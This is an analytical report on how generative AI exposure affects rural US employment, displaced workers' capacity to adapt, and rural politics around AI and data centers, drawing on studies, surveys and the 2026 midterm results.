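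Even so, the estimated effect seems large for a technology that few firms had adopted by 2021. When Huang put the estimates into a model of the whole economy, one more firm in a thousand adopting AI changed the employed share of the population by between −0.20 and +0.15 points, depending on how much money AI saves. The United States has about six million firms with employees, so one in a thousand is roughly three firms for every 100,000 working-age people. A change of 0.2 points would be 200 jobs among those people, or nearly 70 per adopting firm. Firms that use AI are larger than average, but 70 jobs per firm is so many that the estimates may also reflect other changes in the same industries.

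In the model, if AI cuts costs by 27 percent, national employment and pay rise even though the most exposed zones do worse than others. The savings raise incomes and lower prices, so people across the country spend more.

The most relevant study of generative AI is by Yao and Shanoyan, who combined their county exposure scores with federal data on employment by age. They found that after 2022, young workers' employment growth weakened relative to older workers' in highly exposed urban counties. The pattern was weaker in counties that depend on farming, and they found no similar pattern in rural counties generally.

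The urban result is in line with national evidence. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. But researchers disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reviews studies that found falling demand for freelance writing and translation, average employment gains in more exposed sectors, or little overall effect. According to the same review, exposed occupations also tend to be more sensitive to the business cycle.

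Other local studies don't settle whether generative AI has reached rural workplaces or changed employment there. Li, Chu and Lai (2026) used 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 to score neighborhoods in a single large city, Beijing. Yin and colleagues' estimate for US counties depends on which AI model rates the tasks.

*The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* estimates how AI affects employment and pay in urban and rural regions, but its 120 regions are what the paper calls an "illustrative calibration". It names no country, and it lists national labor surveys as data that future users of the method could draw on. Its estimates demonstrate the method and are not evidence of what has happened to jobs. Its average exposure scores for urban and rural regions are also illustrative, although they follow the same pattern that Brookings and the OECD found in real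 data.

### Why finding no rural effect proves little

Yao and Shanoyan's rural result could mean that generative AI has not affected young rural workers, or that its effect is too small to detect in the data. There are several reasons to expect the latter.

AI exposure may affect employment less in rural areas partly because fewer people use AI there. Suppose a given difference in exposure reduces young workers' employment growth by 2 percentage points in urban counties. If the effect is proportional to AI use, and rural people use AI half as much, the same difference would reduce growth by 1 percentage point in rural counties.

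Errors in rural exposure scores would make the effect look smaller still. When a measure contains random error, some counties that look highly exposed are not, and the comparison between high and low scores becomes less sharp. The usual correction factor is:

estimated effect = true effect × (true variation ÷ (true variation + variation from error))

If half the variation in rural scores comes from error, the estimate falls from 1 point to 0.5. That much error is possible because Yao and Shanoyan's scores rely on broad occupation groups and small samples. In a county with 800 workers in their early twenties, 0.5 percent is four jobs, a change that one restaurant opening could hide.

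Averaging across the nearly 2,000 nonmetropolitan counties removes some of this noise. But few of these counties have a large share of professional jobs, so their exposure scores vary less than those of cities. This leaves studies with few highly exposed rural counties to compare with the rest.

Higher interest rates, lower oil prices and staff cuts at some rural hospitals have also affected rural jobs since 2022. A new packing plant or a closed mine can change a small county's employment far more than generative AI probably has so far. Employment in exposed counties may have grown faster or slower than elsewhere for reasons unrelated to AI, and in a small sample those differences may not average out.

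Job counts would also miss cuts in working hours, which are likelier than layoffs in small offices with only one person in each role.

The result is more informative about large effects than small ones. If generative AI had reduced young people's employment as much in exposed rural counties as in exposed cities, the pattern would probably have been at least partly visible across hundreds of counties. Rural areas have therefore probably not yet had a large loss of entry-level jobs to AI.

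### What employers say about jobs

Employers' own reports avoid some of the problems of comparing places. Garcia Luna reports that in the Census survey, about 96 percent of firms using AI said it had not changed their number of employees over the previous six months. The rest were split evenly between adding and cutting staff. At the national AI use rate of 18 percent, a county with 500 employers would have about 90 firms using AI, of which about two would have added jobs and two would have cut them. A rural county would probably have fewer, because its firms use AI less.

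However, 10 percent of firms using AI said it now did tasks that employees used to do. Most of these firms had evidently not reduced staff, perhaps because they gave people other work. Some may have stopped replacing workers who left, which an owner might not attribute to AI. The survey also covers only the firm's own use, so it would miss jobs that a town lost because a distant customer or head office adopted AI.

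How a firm uses AI seems to matter more for jobs than whether it does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more business functions and spent more on it were more likely to report job cuts. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no clear link to cuts after accounting for those two factors. This pattern suggests that a chatbot that helps a rural office manager write emails is unlikely to eliminate anyone's job, while a regional employer that rebuilds its billing or customer service around AI might cut staff in several small towns at once.

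## What happens to workers who lose a job to AI where there are few other employers?

Workers who lose a job where there are few other employers usually take longer to find a new one than workers in large labor markets, lose more pay, and are more likely to have to change occupation or move away. This evidence comes mostly from workplace closures, because no published study appears to have followed rural workers who lost jobs to AI. The main attempt to combine it with AI exposure scores puts the number of Americans who are highly exposed and poorly placed to cope with losing their jobs at 6.1 million. Because it scores occupations rather than places, it probably misses some of the rural workers who would struggle most.

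### Why the same job loss costs more in a small market

A small market is harder on job seekers even if it has as many vacancies per person as a large one. Suppose one in ten advertised office jobs suits a particular medical coder, because of the hours, the pay or the software. In a city with 20 openings over six months, the chance that at least one suits her is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. In a town with two, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. She will probably wait longer in the town, take a job that uses fewer of her skills, or move.

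In *Size Matters*, Moretti and Yi (2024) tested this idea on 423,000 US workers who lost their jobs in 120,000 firm closures between 2011 and 2017. They defined a market as one industry in one commuting zone, such as hospitals in and around a particular city, and compared workers from larger and smaller industries in the same zone. The two groups had similar employment and earnings in the six quarters before the closures, so the results are probably not due to larger industries having better workers. The table compares a market larger than 90 percent of the others with one larger than only 10 percent.

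| Advantage of workers from the larger market | High school graduates | College graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a job within a year | 7.3 points more likely | 10.7 points more likely |
| Change in earnings after a year | 7.0% better | 19.0% better |
| New job lasting more than a year | 5.0 points more likely | 10.0 points more likely |
| Having to move to another commuting zone | 22.4 points less likely | 24.9 points less likely |

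Spouses also gained more work in the larger markets, which helps a household get by on one lost paycheck.

These figures compare industries within an area, not rural areas with cities. Most industries in a rural county are small, so the findings probably apply there, but they leave out other rural difficulties such as the distance to the next town. Moretti and Yi mostly find larger effects in industries whose workers rarely leave for another industry, such as hospitals. A general office clerk can work for a bank, a school or a feed store, but a medical coder in a county with one hospital has nowhere else nearby to do the same job.

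Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Thick-market effects and churning in the labor market*, found that workers in sparse areas change occupation and industry more often than workers in dense areas, including after losing a job involuntarily. Younger workers, however, switch more in dense areas, perhaps because they have more jobs to try out there. An experienced worker who is forced to switch usually loses the value of skills that employers pay for only in the old occupation.

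Fewer employers can also mean lower pay in the next job. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2021), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, estimate that wages are 3 percent lower in a market at the 95th percentile of employer concentration than in a typical one, or about $1,200 a year on a $40,000 job. The effect is at least four times as large in occupations people rarely leave as in those they often leave. The estimates cover metropolitan areas, so they don't include the counties with the fewest employers.

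The most detailed evidence on who loses most comes from Sweden. In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023) compared workers whose workplaces closed with similar workers whose workplaces stayed open. Closures reduced earnings by 24 percent on average in the short run, and about a third of that loss remained ten years later. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict each worker's loss and tested it on closures not used in training. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses lost 46 percent of their earnings, and the tenth with the smallest lost 6 percent. For the hardest-hit workers, most of the loss came from being out of work rather than from taking a worse job.

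Athey and colleagues also ranked places by how much workers lost, after adjusting for differences between the workers. The quarter of places with the largest losses had about a seventh of the population density of the quarter with the smallest. They also had higher unemployment (10.4 percent against 6.3) and more manufacturing, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of density. Young graduates lost less than 10 percent of their earnings, while older workers who had not finished high school lost over 40 percent. The gap between vulnerable and resilient workers was wider in weak labor markets than in strong ones. A 58-year-old clerk without a degree, laid off in a sparsely populated county with high unemployment, has several of these disadvantages at once.

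Workers who lose a job to AI could lose more than those whose employer closes. When a sawmill closes, the hospital and the bank still need bookkeepers. If AI speeds up bookkeeping everywhere, other local employers may stop hiring bookkeepers too. Current staff would lose less if employers cut jobs only by leaving vacancies unfilled.

### How the adaptive capacity index works

Adaptive capacity means the resources that workers have to get through a job loss. Manning and Aguirre score it for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 percent of the US workforce, using four measures:

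1. Savings. They take the median "net liquid wealth" of people in the occupation, which is what they own apart from homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances. They use its logarithm, so an extra $5,000 counts for more in an occupation with little saved.
2. Transferable skills. They compare the occupation's O\*NET skills and work activities with those of other occupations, giving more weight to occupations that have many jobs and that the government expects to grow.
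3. Density. They average the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work, again using logarithms.
4. Age. They take the share of people in the occupation who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.

The formula for transferable skills is:

transferability = Σ (jobs × similarity × (1 + forecast growth)) ÷ Σ (jobs × (1 + forecast growth))

Suppose a clerk could move to only two occupations, each with a million jobs. One has a similarity of 0.9 and is forecast to shrink by 10 percent, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and is forecast to grow by 10 percent. The clerk's transferability is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.1) ÷ (0.9 + 1.1), or 0.68. Without the forecasts it would be 0.70, so moderate growth or decline changes the result only slightly.

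Manning and Aguirre cap the extreme values of each measure, then express it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average occupation. They reverse the sign for age, average the four numbers and rank the occupations from 0 to 100. An occupation at 20 has a higher capacity than the occupations of 20 percent of US workers. They weight the four measures equally for simplicity, not because evidence shows that they matter equally.

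They then compare the ranking with the middle version of the Eloundou scores. They count an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.46, which puts it in the top quarter of the workforce for exposure. They count it as vulnerable if it is also in the bottom quarter for capacity.

### Who is exposed and poorly placed to cope

Workers with high exposure to AI generally have more capacity to adapt to job loss (the correlation is 0.50). Of the 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, including many software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for capacity. About 86 percent of this last group are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

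The 6.1 million workers are in ten occupations. The table shows the largest of these and two others that miss the cut-off, one narrowly and one clearly.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Capacity rank | Workers | Among the 6.1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 0.58 | 11 | 170,000 | Yes |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 0.59 | 14 | 1.7 million | Yes |
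| General office clerks | 0.50 | 22 | 2.5 million | Yes |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.62 | 23 | 831,000 | Yes |
| Insurance sales agents | 0.53 | 24 | 469,000 | Yes |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.58 | 30 | 965,000 | No |
| Legal secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.75 | 37 | 155,000 | No |

General secretaries and office clerks account for more than two-thirds of the total, so the count is sensitive to the cutoff. Raising it from the 25th percentile to just above the 30th would add receptionists, insurance claims clerks, tax preparers and interpreters, about 1.3 million people in all.

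That sensitivity may help explain why a second set of figures is in circulation. An undated abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research's page for the book chapter by Manning and Aguirre covers 300 occupations and puts only 3.3 million workers, or 2.5 percent, in the vulnerable group. The full text of January 9, 2026 gives 356 occupations and 6.1 million workers. The bureau's page for the working paper gives the same figures as the full text, and in July it still listed the chapter as forthcoming. The larger figure is the better one to use, and the smaller one probably comes from an earlier draft, though it could be a later revision. The abstract doesn't explain the difference, but general office clerks alone, at the 22nd percentile, could account for most of it if a change in method moved them across the cutoff.

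### College towns and state capitals

Manning and Aguirre also calculated the share of local workers in the vulnerable occupations for 927 metropolitan and micropolitan areas. The share averages 3.9 percent and ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 percent, with nine in ten areas between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. The highest shares are in college towns (such as Laramie, Wyoming; Stillwater, Oklahoma; and Huntsville, Texas), state capitals (such as Springfield, Illinois; Frankfort, Kentucky; and Carson City, Nevada), and small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Technology centers have below-average shares, with 2.9 percent in San Jose and 3.4 percent in San Francisco.

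Universities and state governments employ many secretaries and clerks, and these employers make up a large part of a small town's job market. Large cities still have most of the workers at risk. If 3.4 percent of workers are at risk, a city with two million workers has 68,000 of them, while a town with 20,000 workers has fewer than 1,400 even at the highest rate of 6.9 percent. But if a university is the town's largest employer of clerks, those at risk have few other employers to apply to, though public employers may also be slower to cut staff.

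### The same score in every county

These local figures do not measure how hard it would be to find work in Laramie or Frankfort. Manning and Aguirre score capacity by occupation, so a clerk in a remote county gets the national score for clerks. The map shows where the vulnerable occupations have many jobs. Two areas with the same share of clerks get the same result even if one has 50 employers hiring clerks and the other has two.

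The problem is clearest in the density measure. Suppose that 80 percent of clerks work in areas with 400 workers per square mile and 20 percent in areas with 20. The average of the logarithms is 0.8 × 5.99 + 0.2 × 3.00, or 5.39, which corresponds to about 220 workers per square mile. The measure assigns that figure to every clerk, including those in the sparse areas, where it is 11 times the actual density. It also leaves out clerks in the most rural counties, because it covers only metropolitan and micropolitan areas.

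Two of the other measures probably err in the same direction. The index compares a clerk's skills with the skills used in jobs across the country, but the most similar jobs may not exist within driving distance. Rural clerks may also be older than the national average for clerks, since many rural counties have older populations. It is unclear which way the savings measure errs, since rural pay is often lower but so are housing costs.

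Correcting these errors would add rural workers in occupations that rank higher nationally, but it would not change the count of clerks, who are already in the vulnerable group. A receptionist in a town with one clinic and one law office could easily fall below the cutoff, even though receptionists as a group are just above it. In a county with 5,000 workers, the national average of 3.9 percent gives 195 vulnerable workers. Including the four occupations just above the cutoff, in their national proportions, would add about 40.

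The index may overstate capacity most for rural professionals. Highly exposed occupations tend to be in dense places (the correlation is 0.43), which raises the scores of accountants, programmers and analysts wherever they live. Moretti and Yi find that being in a small market reduces earnings far more for college graduates than for high school graduates. Professionals usually have more savings, but an accountant whose only local employer cuts the finance department could still be much worse off than the national score implies.

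Manning and colleagues acknowledge that two office clerks may face very different local job markets, and that someone who has spent a career at one small company has fewer options than a younger person with the same job title in San Francisco. They also warn that their index works best when job losses are isolated. If AI reduced demand for several kinds of clerk at once, the number of remaining jobs could matter more than workers' savings or skills.

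A better rural estimate would replace the national density, age and job figures with local ones. Density would be simple to replace because Manning and Aguirre's formula already uses local data. Savings would be the hardest because those figures require only 15 survey respondents per occupation, too few to break down by county.

### Black workers in the rural South

Scores for whole occupations also hide differences between groups of workers. The Joint Center's *Opportunities and Challenges of AI for Black Workers in the Rural South* (2026), from a think tank that studies policy affecting Black Americans, argues that discussion of AI in rural America largely ignores Black workers. It reports that they are overrepresented in 17 of the 30 occupations most vulnerable to automation, in fields such as manufacturing, food service and security. The gap it gives is modest, at 13.7 percent against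 12.3 percent.

Plant and service jobs are mostly outside Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable group, because robots and cameras threaten them more than language models do. A rural county in Alabama could therefore have plant or service workers at risk whom the AI indices miss, in addition to the clerks they identify.

The Joint Center also interviewed people who work in education, job training and technology, mainly in Alabama. According to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Report Examines the Future of Artificial Intelligence for the Black Rural Workforce* (2026), interviewees described workers who are curious about AI but wary of its economic and environmental effects, and communities worried that land purchases for AI projects will break up land that families have owned for generations. The interviews help identify concerns, but they are secondhand accounts of workers' views from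 professionals, and they cannot show how common each view is.

The report mainly proposes community benefit agreements, which are binding contracts between a community and a developer on matters such as hiring, training and pollution. An agreement that reserved jobs or training places for residents would give displaced workers another local employer. Such agreements can help only where a developer wants to build.

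### Moving, commuting and working remotely

Workers can leave a thin labor market, but studies disagree about how many do. Athey and colleagues found that losing a job had almost no effect on whether Swedish workers were employed in a different commuting zone three years later. That measure is based on where people work, so it should include long commutes as well as moves. In Germany, Neffke, Otto and Hidalgo (2018) found that displaced workers who returned to work were 33 percent more likely to change region than similar workers who had kept their jobs, and 65 percent more likely to change industry. If three in 100 workers would normally change region, a 33 percent increase would raise that to four.

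The American results point to much more movement. Workers from the smallest markets in Moretti and Yi's data were over 20 percentage points more likely to relocate than those from the largest. This compares the two extremes of market size, and national differences in housing or unemployment benefits may also matter. Even in the United States, moving is a burden of having few local options, and households that leave take their spending out of the local economy.

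Older workers are the least likely to move away. Manning and Aguirre cite a study of mass layoffs in which workers under 50 had virtually no lasting loss of employment because they were more mobile, while employment among those aged 51 to 65 was 3.4 percentage points lower four years later. Clerks in a small town may also have other reasons to stay, such as a house that would sell for little, relatives nearby who need care or, as in the Joint Center's interviews, a family's long ties to its land.

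Workers who commute farther can keep their house but spend much of their pay on driving. If a clerk finds a $38,000 job 60 miles away, driving 120 miles a day for 230 days a year adds up to 27,600 miles. At 30 cents a mile for fuel and wear, that costs about $8,300, more than a fifth of the salary, and the trips take over 450 hours a year. A clerk who lived 15 miles from a city would spend a quarter as much on driving, so losing a job can cost workers much more in one rural county than in another with the same exposure score.

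Remote work avoids both costs, and it is a realistic option for some of the workers most exposed to AI, such as medical coders. However, remote applicants compete with people across the country, and the jobs people can do from home are mostly office jobs that language models can speed up. Software that replaces a coder at a local hospital may also have reduced openings at distant ones. There appear to be no good estimates of how many displaced rural workers find remote jobs.

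Workers who lose a job to AI may benefit for longer if they retrain for less exposed work. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) estimate that the gain from training for people from highly exposed occupations rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. They attribute most of this to moves into less exposed occupations. Rural areas have many such jobs, including nursing and the skilled trades. But the estimates are not specific to rural places, and a small county may have no training provider nearby and only a few openings a year in each occupation. Many of the less exposed jobs are also physically demanding and do not suit some of the older clerks who have the fewest alternatives.

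## Where does exposure create political pressure over AI?

The counties most exposed to AI are mostly urban and mostly vote Democratic, so fear of losing a job to AI should put more pressure on politicians in cities than in rural areas. But the AI issue on the most American ballots in 2026 was data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. Companies plan to build two-thirds of the new ones in rural areas, so these places matter in AI politics for reasons that exposure scores do not measure.

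### How the most exposed counties vote

In *The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings report, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) compare counties' exposure with their votes in the 2024 presidential election. They measure a county's exposure by averaging Anthropic's usage-based scores across its jobs.

Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic, although Democrats won fewer than a fifth of all US counties. Those 62 hold 75 percent of the group's population and include Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Minneapolis. States follow a similar pattern. Exposure is 13 to 17 percent in Massachusetts, New York and California, and 10 to 11 percent in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota, which all voted Republican.

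Measuring exposure with Claude's records probably makes its link with Democratic voting look stronger, because those records overrepresent programmers, who cluster in Democratic cities. A county map based on Yin and Ogut's corrected scores, which rank clerks and cashiers near the top, would probably show a weaker link, but nobody seems to have made one.

Muro and colleagues warn that the partisan gap reflects the jobs people hold, not their ideology. They cite Bloom and Makridis (2026), *The Politics of AI*, which used Gallup's survey panel of US workers. In early 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans frequently used AI at work. This gap was not statistically significant after controlling for education, and it reversed among people in the same occupations and industries.

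Education alone can produce a gap of this size. In Bloom and Makridis' sample, 57 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans have a college degree. If, hypothetically, 38 percent of graduates and 18 percent of other workers used AI frequently, regardless of party, then 29 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans would be frequent users.

Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to expect technology to eliminate their jobs (14.1 percent and 13.1 percent). By early 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened, which education and occupation do not explain. Democrats are probably the more worried group, since they were slightly more worried in the earlier data. One quarter's figures are weak evidence, but if the gap keeps growing, two people with the same job could come to disagree about AI because of their party.

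### What trade and robots did to votes

Earlier economic shocks hit different places. Bloom and Makridis note that studies of import competition and industrial robots generally found more exposure in Republican-voting areas. Many of these were smaller industrial towns, where a plant closure left workers with few other employers.

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which imports, offshoring and automation reduced demand for labor, displaced workers and tended to raise support for right-leaning parties. Workers mostly blamed foreign trade and immigration for their insecurity, even when machines had contributed to it. Local booms can also shift votes. One study in the review found that the growth of fracking doubled the chance that a Republican candidate would unseat a Democrat.

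Antoniades and colleagues then look for an effect of AI itself. They measure how much of the demand for workers in each county comes from jobs that require AI skills, and use a shift-share method to compare how counties' votes changed between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Where the measure was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 points more. They suggest that moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a stronger local economy, and that the new jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic.

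This result is weak evidence about people who lose work to AI, because the measure counts jobs that AI creates. The first cause also depends on which party holds the presidency. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president for most of the period, and the same voters might now reward Republicans for a boom. The estimate also seems too large to be a direct effect, since one standard deviation is about 0.1 percent of vacancies, or one extra AI job advertisement in a county with 1,000. Antoniades and colleagues account for robots, imports and the pandemic, but their measure may still reflect other changes in places where technology companies were growing.

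### Would AI job losses move votes in the same way?

There are several reasons to expect a weaker political reaction to AI than to factory closures. Manning and Aguirre found that highly exposed workers usually have more savings and more employers nearby, so fewer of them would go without work for as long as many did after plants closed. Exposure to AI also varies less between places than factory work did, so the damage is less likely to be concentrated in particular towns. Many exposed counties already vote heavily Democratic, and a swing of several points in San Francisco, for example, would not change who wins there.

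Well-paid professionals vote at higher rates than factory workers and have easier access to politicians and the press. If many of them lost their jobs to AI, politicians might respond sooner than they did to job losses in factory towns. The professionals may also be quicker to blame the technology, since the companies selling it say openly that it can do office work. These are guesses based on what is known about the two groups, because there has not yet been a large wave of AI layoffs to test them against.

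Exposure to AI could create more political pressure in swing states than in safe ones. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by Bhaskar Chakravorti of Digital Planet that swing states have one-sixth of the jobs most vulnerable to AI, worth $119.5 billion in income. The seven states that campaigns usually treat as competitive have about 18 percent of the country's population, so their share of these jobs is roughly proportional to their population or slightly lower.

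Small shifts can still decide these states. Donald Trump won Wisconsin by about 29,000 votes in 2024. Digital Planet projects a national job loss of about 6 percent, and the same loss among Wisconsin's roughly three million workers would put about 180,000 people out of work. If one in 12 of them switched from the winning party to the losing one, the result would flip. Muro and colleagues rate Wisconsin's exposure as moderate, and Arizona's and Georgia's as among the 15 highest.

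### Are AI and jobs a minor issue for rural voters?

If exposure drove political concern, rural voters would care less than urban ones about AI and jobs. Their stated priorities fit that account. The Associated Press and KFF, a health policy organization, polled more than 2,000 rural registered voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. These voters most wanted candidates to address the cost of living and health care costs (Scribner 2026, *The most pressing midterm issues for rural voters*). About three-quarters rated the cost of living in their communities "only fair" or "poor" (Swenson, Tribble and Sanders 2026, *Takeaways*).

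However, rural voters do not feel safe from AI. *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of Texas voters.

| Share of Texas voters who | Rural (%) | Suburban (%) | Urban (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to hurt the economy | 55 | 54 | 36 |
| Expect AI to hurt their current job | 26 | 23 | 16 |
| Expect AI to help their career prospects | 12 | 16 | 34 |
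| Expect AI to help their personal finances | 14 | 21 | 32 |
| Oppose a data center in their community | 62 | 60 | 45 |

Urban Texans are the least afraid of AI, even though their jobs are more exposed to it. Party does not explain the difference, because rural Texans lean Republican and Republicans in the poll were more optimistic about AI than Democrats were. Exposure scores are therefore a poor guide to who worries about AI, at least in Texas.

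Rural people also use AI less, which may explain a small part of their pessimism. In a national survey described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. If 15 more people in every 100 were nonusers instead of heavy users, pessimism would rise by about 4 points, compared with the 19-point gap between rural and urban Texans on the economy.

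Rural voters rank job losses from AI low among their concerns, probably because few of them have seen any. But many expect AI to harm them, and very few expect it to help.

### Data centers

The strongest evidence about rural AI politics concerns data centers. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, found that about 1,000 planned data centers, or 67 percent, are in rural areas, compared with 400, or 13 percent, of those now operating. Almost two-fifths of planned centers are in counties that have none. The analysis uses the Census definition of rural, so many of the rural sites are probably in the countryside of metropolitan counties.

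A data center for AI typically needs 500 to 800 acres, often farmland, and a lot of electricity and water. In February 2026, White, Low and colleagues (2026, *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers*) surveyed about 1,000 US adults about their worries over the effects of AI and data centers, rated from 1 to 7. Rural respondents worried most about electricity costs, with an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.17 for all respondents. They were also 11 percentage points more likely than urban respondents to be very worried about those costs. Concern about water did not differ significantly by type of place. It may depend more on region, since ranchers in dry parts of Texas raised it often in the 2026 campaign.

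Opposition to data centers extends beyond rural areas. Nationally, 61 percent of adults in the Annenberg survey opposed new data centers in their area in the summer of 2026, up from 49 percent in the spring. Majorities of both parties were opposed. Views of AI in general did not change over the same months, so growing hostility to AI cannot explain the increase. Henson argues that doubts about AI feed opposition to data centers, and those doubts may still help explain why opposition was already high in the spring.

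Researchers disagree about whether living near a data center changes people's minds. Seets and Radde found little difference in opinion between people who live near one and those who do not. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, found that opposition is more common where data centers already operate. Global Strategy Group's poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), found the most hostility among rural voters in counties with a disputed project, 46 percent of whom viewed data centers unfavorably and 34 percent favorably. But the pollsters chose those counties partly because residents had already objected, and they interviewed only 272 people there.

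### Few jobs for the host county

Rural residents have some reason to doubt that data centers bring jobs. Yue and Zeng compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by about 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent in metropolitan counties, but the gains in both were negligible in less populous counties. Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that cities already have.

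Dany Bahar and Greg Wright report smaller effects in *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Brookings, 2026). Because companies tend to choose counties that are already growing, they compared places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. They estimate that a data center adds roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, leaves wages unchanged, and raises home prices by 2 to 5 percent. Their comparison accounts better for existing growth, but it relies on only 52 canceled projects.

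The costs of a data center reach more people than its jobs do. Yue and Zeng estimate that retail electricity prices rise by about 5 percent after a data center opens, though they are less certain of this effect than of the others they measured. In a county with 10,000 households paying $150 a month for power, 100 new jobs would go to at most one household in 100, while every household would pay about $90 more a year. Utilities usually serve several counties, so customers in neighboring counties could pay more too, even though their counties would get none of the property tax.

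A rural county probably gains mainly through tax revenue. A large campus can become one of the county's biggest taxpayers, but how much it pays depends on the tax breaks local officials grant. White and colleagues point out that many small places rely on volunteer mayors or part-time officials, who must negotiate with a company's lawyers, engineers and financial analysts.

### The complaint about being left out

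A third account of rural AI politics is that people object less to the technology than to bearing its burdens while others get the gains. In the Texas poll, only 14 percent of rural voters expected AI to help their finances, less than half the urban share. Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, describes an advertisement by Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, that linked data centers to companies that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up".

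If this account is right, better terms should win over some opponents, and there is some evidence that they do. In the Global Strategy Group poll, voters opposed a data center in their community by 9 points but supported one by 31 points if it ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels. Most rural voters in the counties with disputed projects also supported the clean-energy version. The shift is probably larger than a real project would produce, because the poll tested messages for a group that promotes clean energy. In the same poll, 76 percent of voters would make data centers pay the full cost of the power and grid equipment they need.

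Some towns want data centers. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide pause on new data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because the pause would have stopped a $550 million project to turn a closed paper mill in the town of Jay into a data center. Towns that have lost their main employer may be more willing than farming counties to accept such projects.

Nobody appears to have tested this account, for example by asking rural voters whether they would accept a data center in return for a fixed share of its taxes. The complaint about costs has stronger support in polls and election results. The two complaints overlap, since a household that pays more for power and gets nothing in return has both.

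### What happened in the November 2026 midterms

Voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from the election reference site Ballotpedia. They approved 27 limits or statements of opposition, including five full bans, and rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

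Many of the measures were in small places. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused to rezone residential land for industry at four sites. Janesville, Wisconsin, the center of a small metro that lost its General Motors assembly plant in the 2008 recession, now requires a public vote on any project over $450 million at the plant's former site. Perry, Ohio, will require developers of very large data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. The Janesville and Perry measures set conditions without banning projects, which fits the idea that some voters want better terms.

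The 41 measures show that opponents win when the question reaches the ballot, but not how rural America as a whole would vote. Twenty-one were in Ohio, eight of the others were only advisory, and places without a dispute had no reason to hold a vote.

The races for office are harder to interpret. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Campaigns still spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, called opposition to data centers critical to the victory.

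Winning candidates' explanations of why they won are weak evidence, especially in a year when Democrats gained almost everywhere and voters were angry about prices. In 32 of the 34 governor's races the Associated Press had called, the winner supported stronger regulation of data centers. Many losing candidates probably did too, so that position cannot have decided many races. In Wisconsin, pressure from a Republican opponent led the Democratic candidate to switch from opposing a moratorium to supporting one.

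Data centers probably mattered mainly because they gave candidates a local example of rising costs, which rural voters already cared about. There is no similar sign from the midterms that exposure to job loss changed how rural people voted.

### Two senators for every state

Federal rules need the support of senators from states where AI threatens fewer jobs. The four such states named above, Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota, have eight senators for about 7.6 million people. Massachusetts, New York and California have six for about 66 million, and probably have around ten times as many exposed jobs as the four low-exposure states.

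This is easy to overstate. Scores of 10 or 11 percent are not far below 13, so senators from Mississippi also represent many office workers. The ranking of states also depends on the index, and the broad version of the Iceberg Index puts South Dakota above California. The Senate also gives extra weight to small states with many exposed jobs, such as Delaware with its banks.

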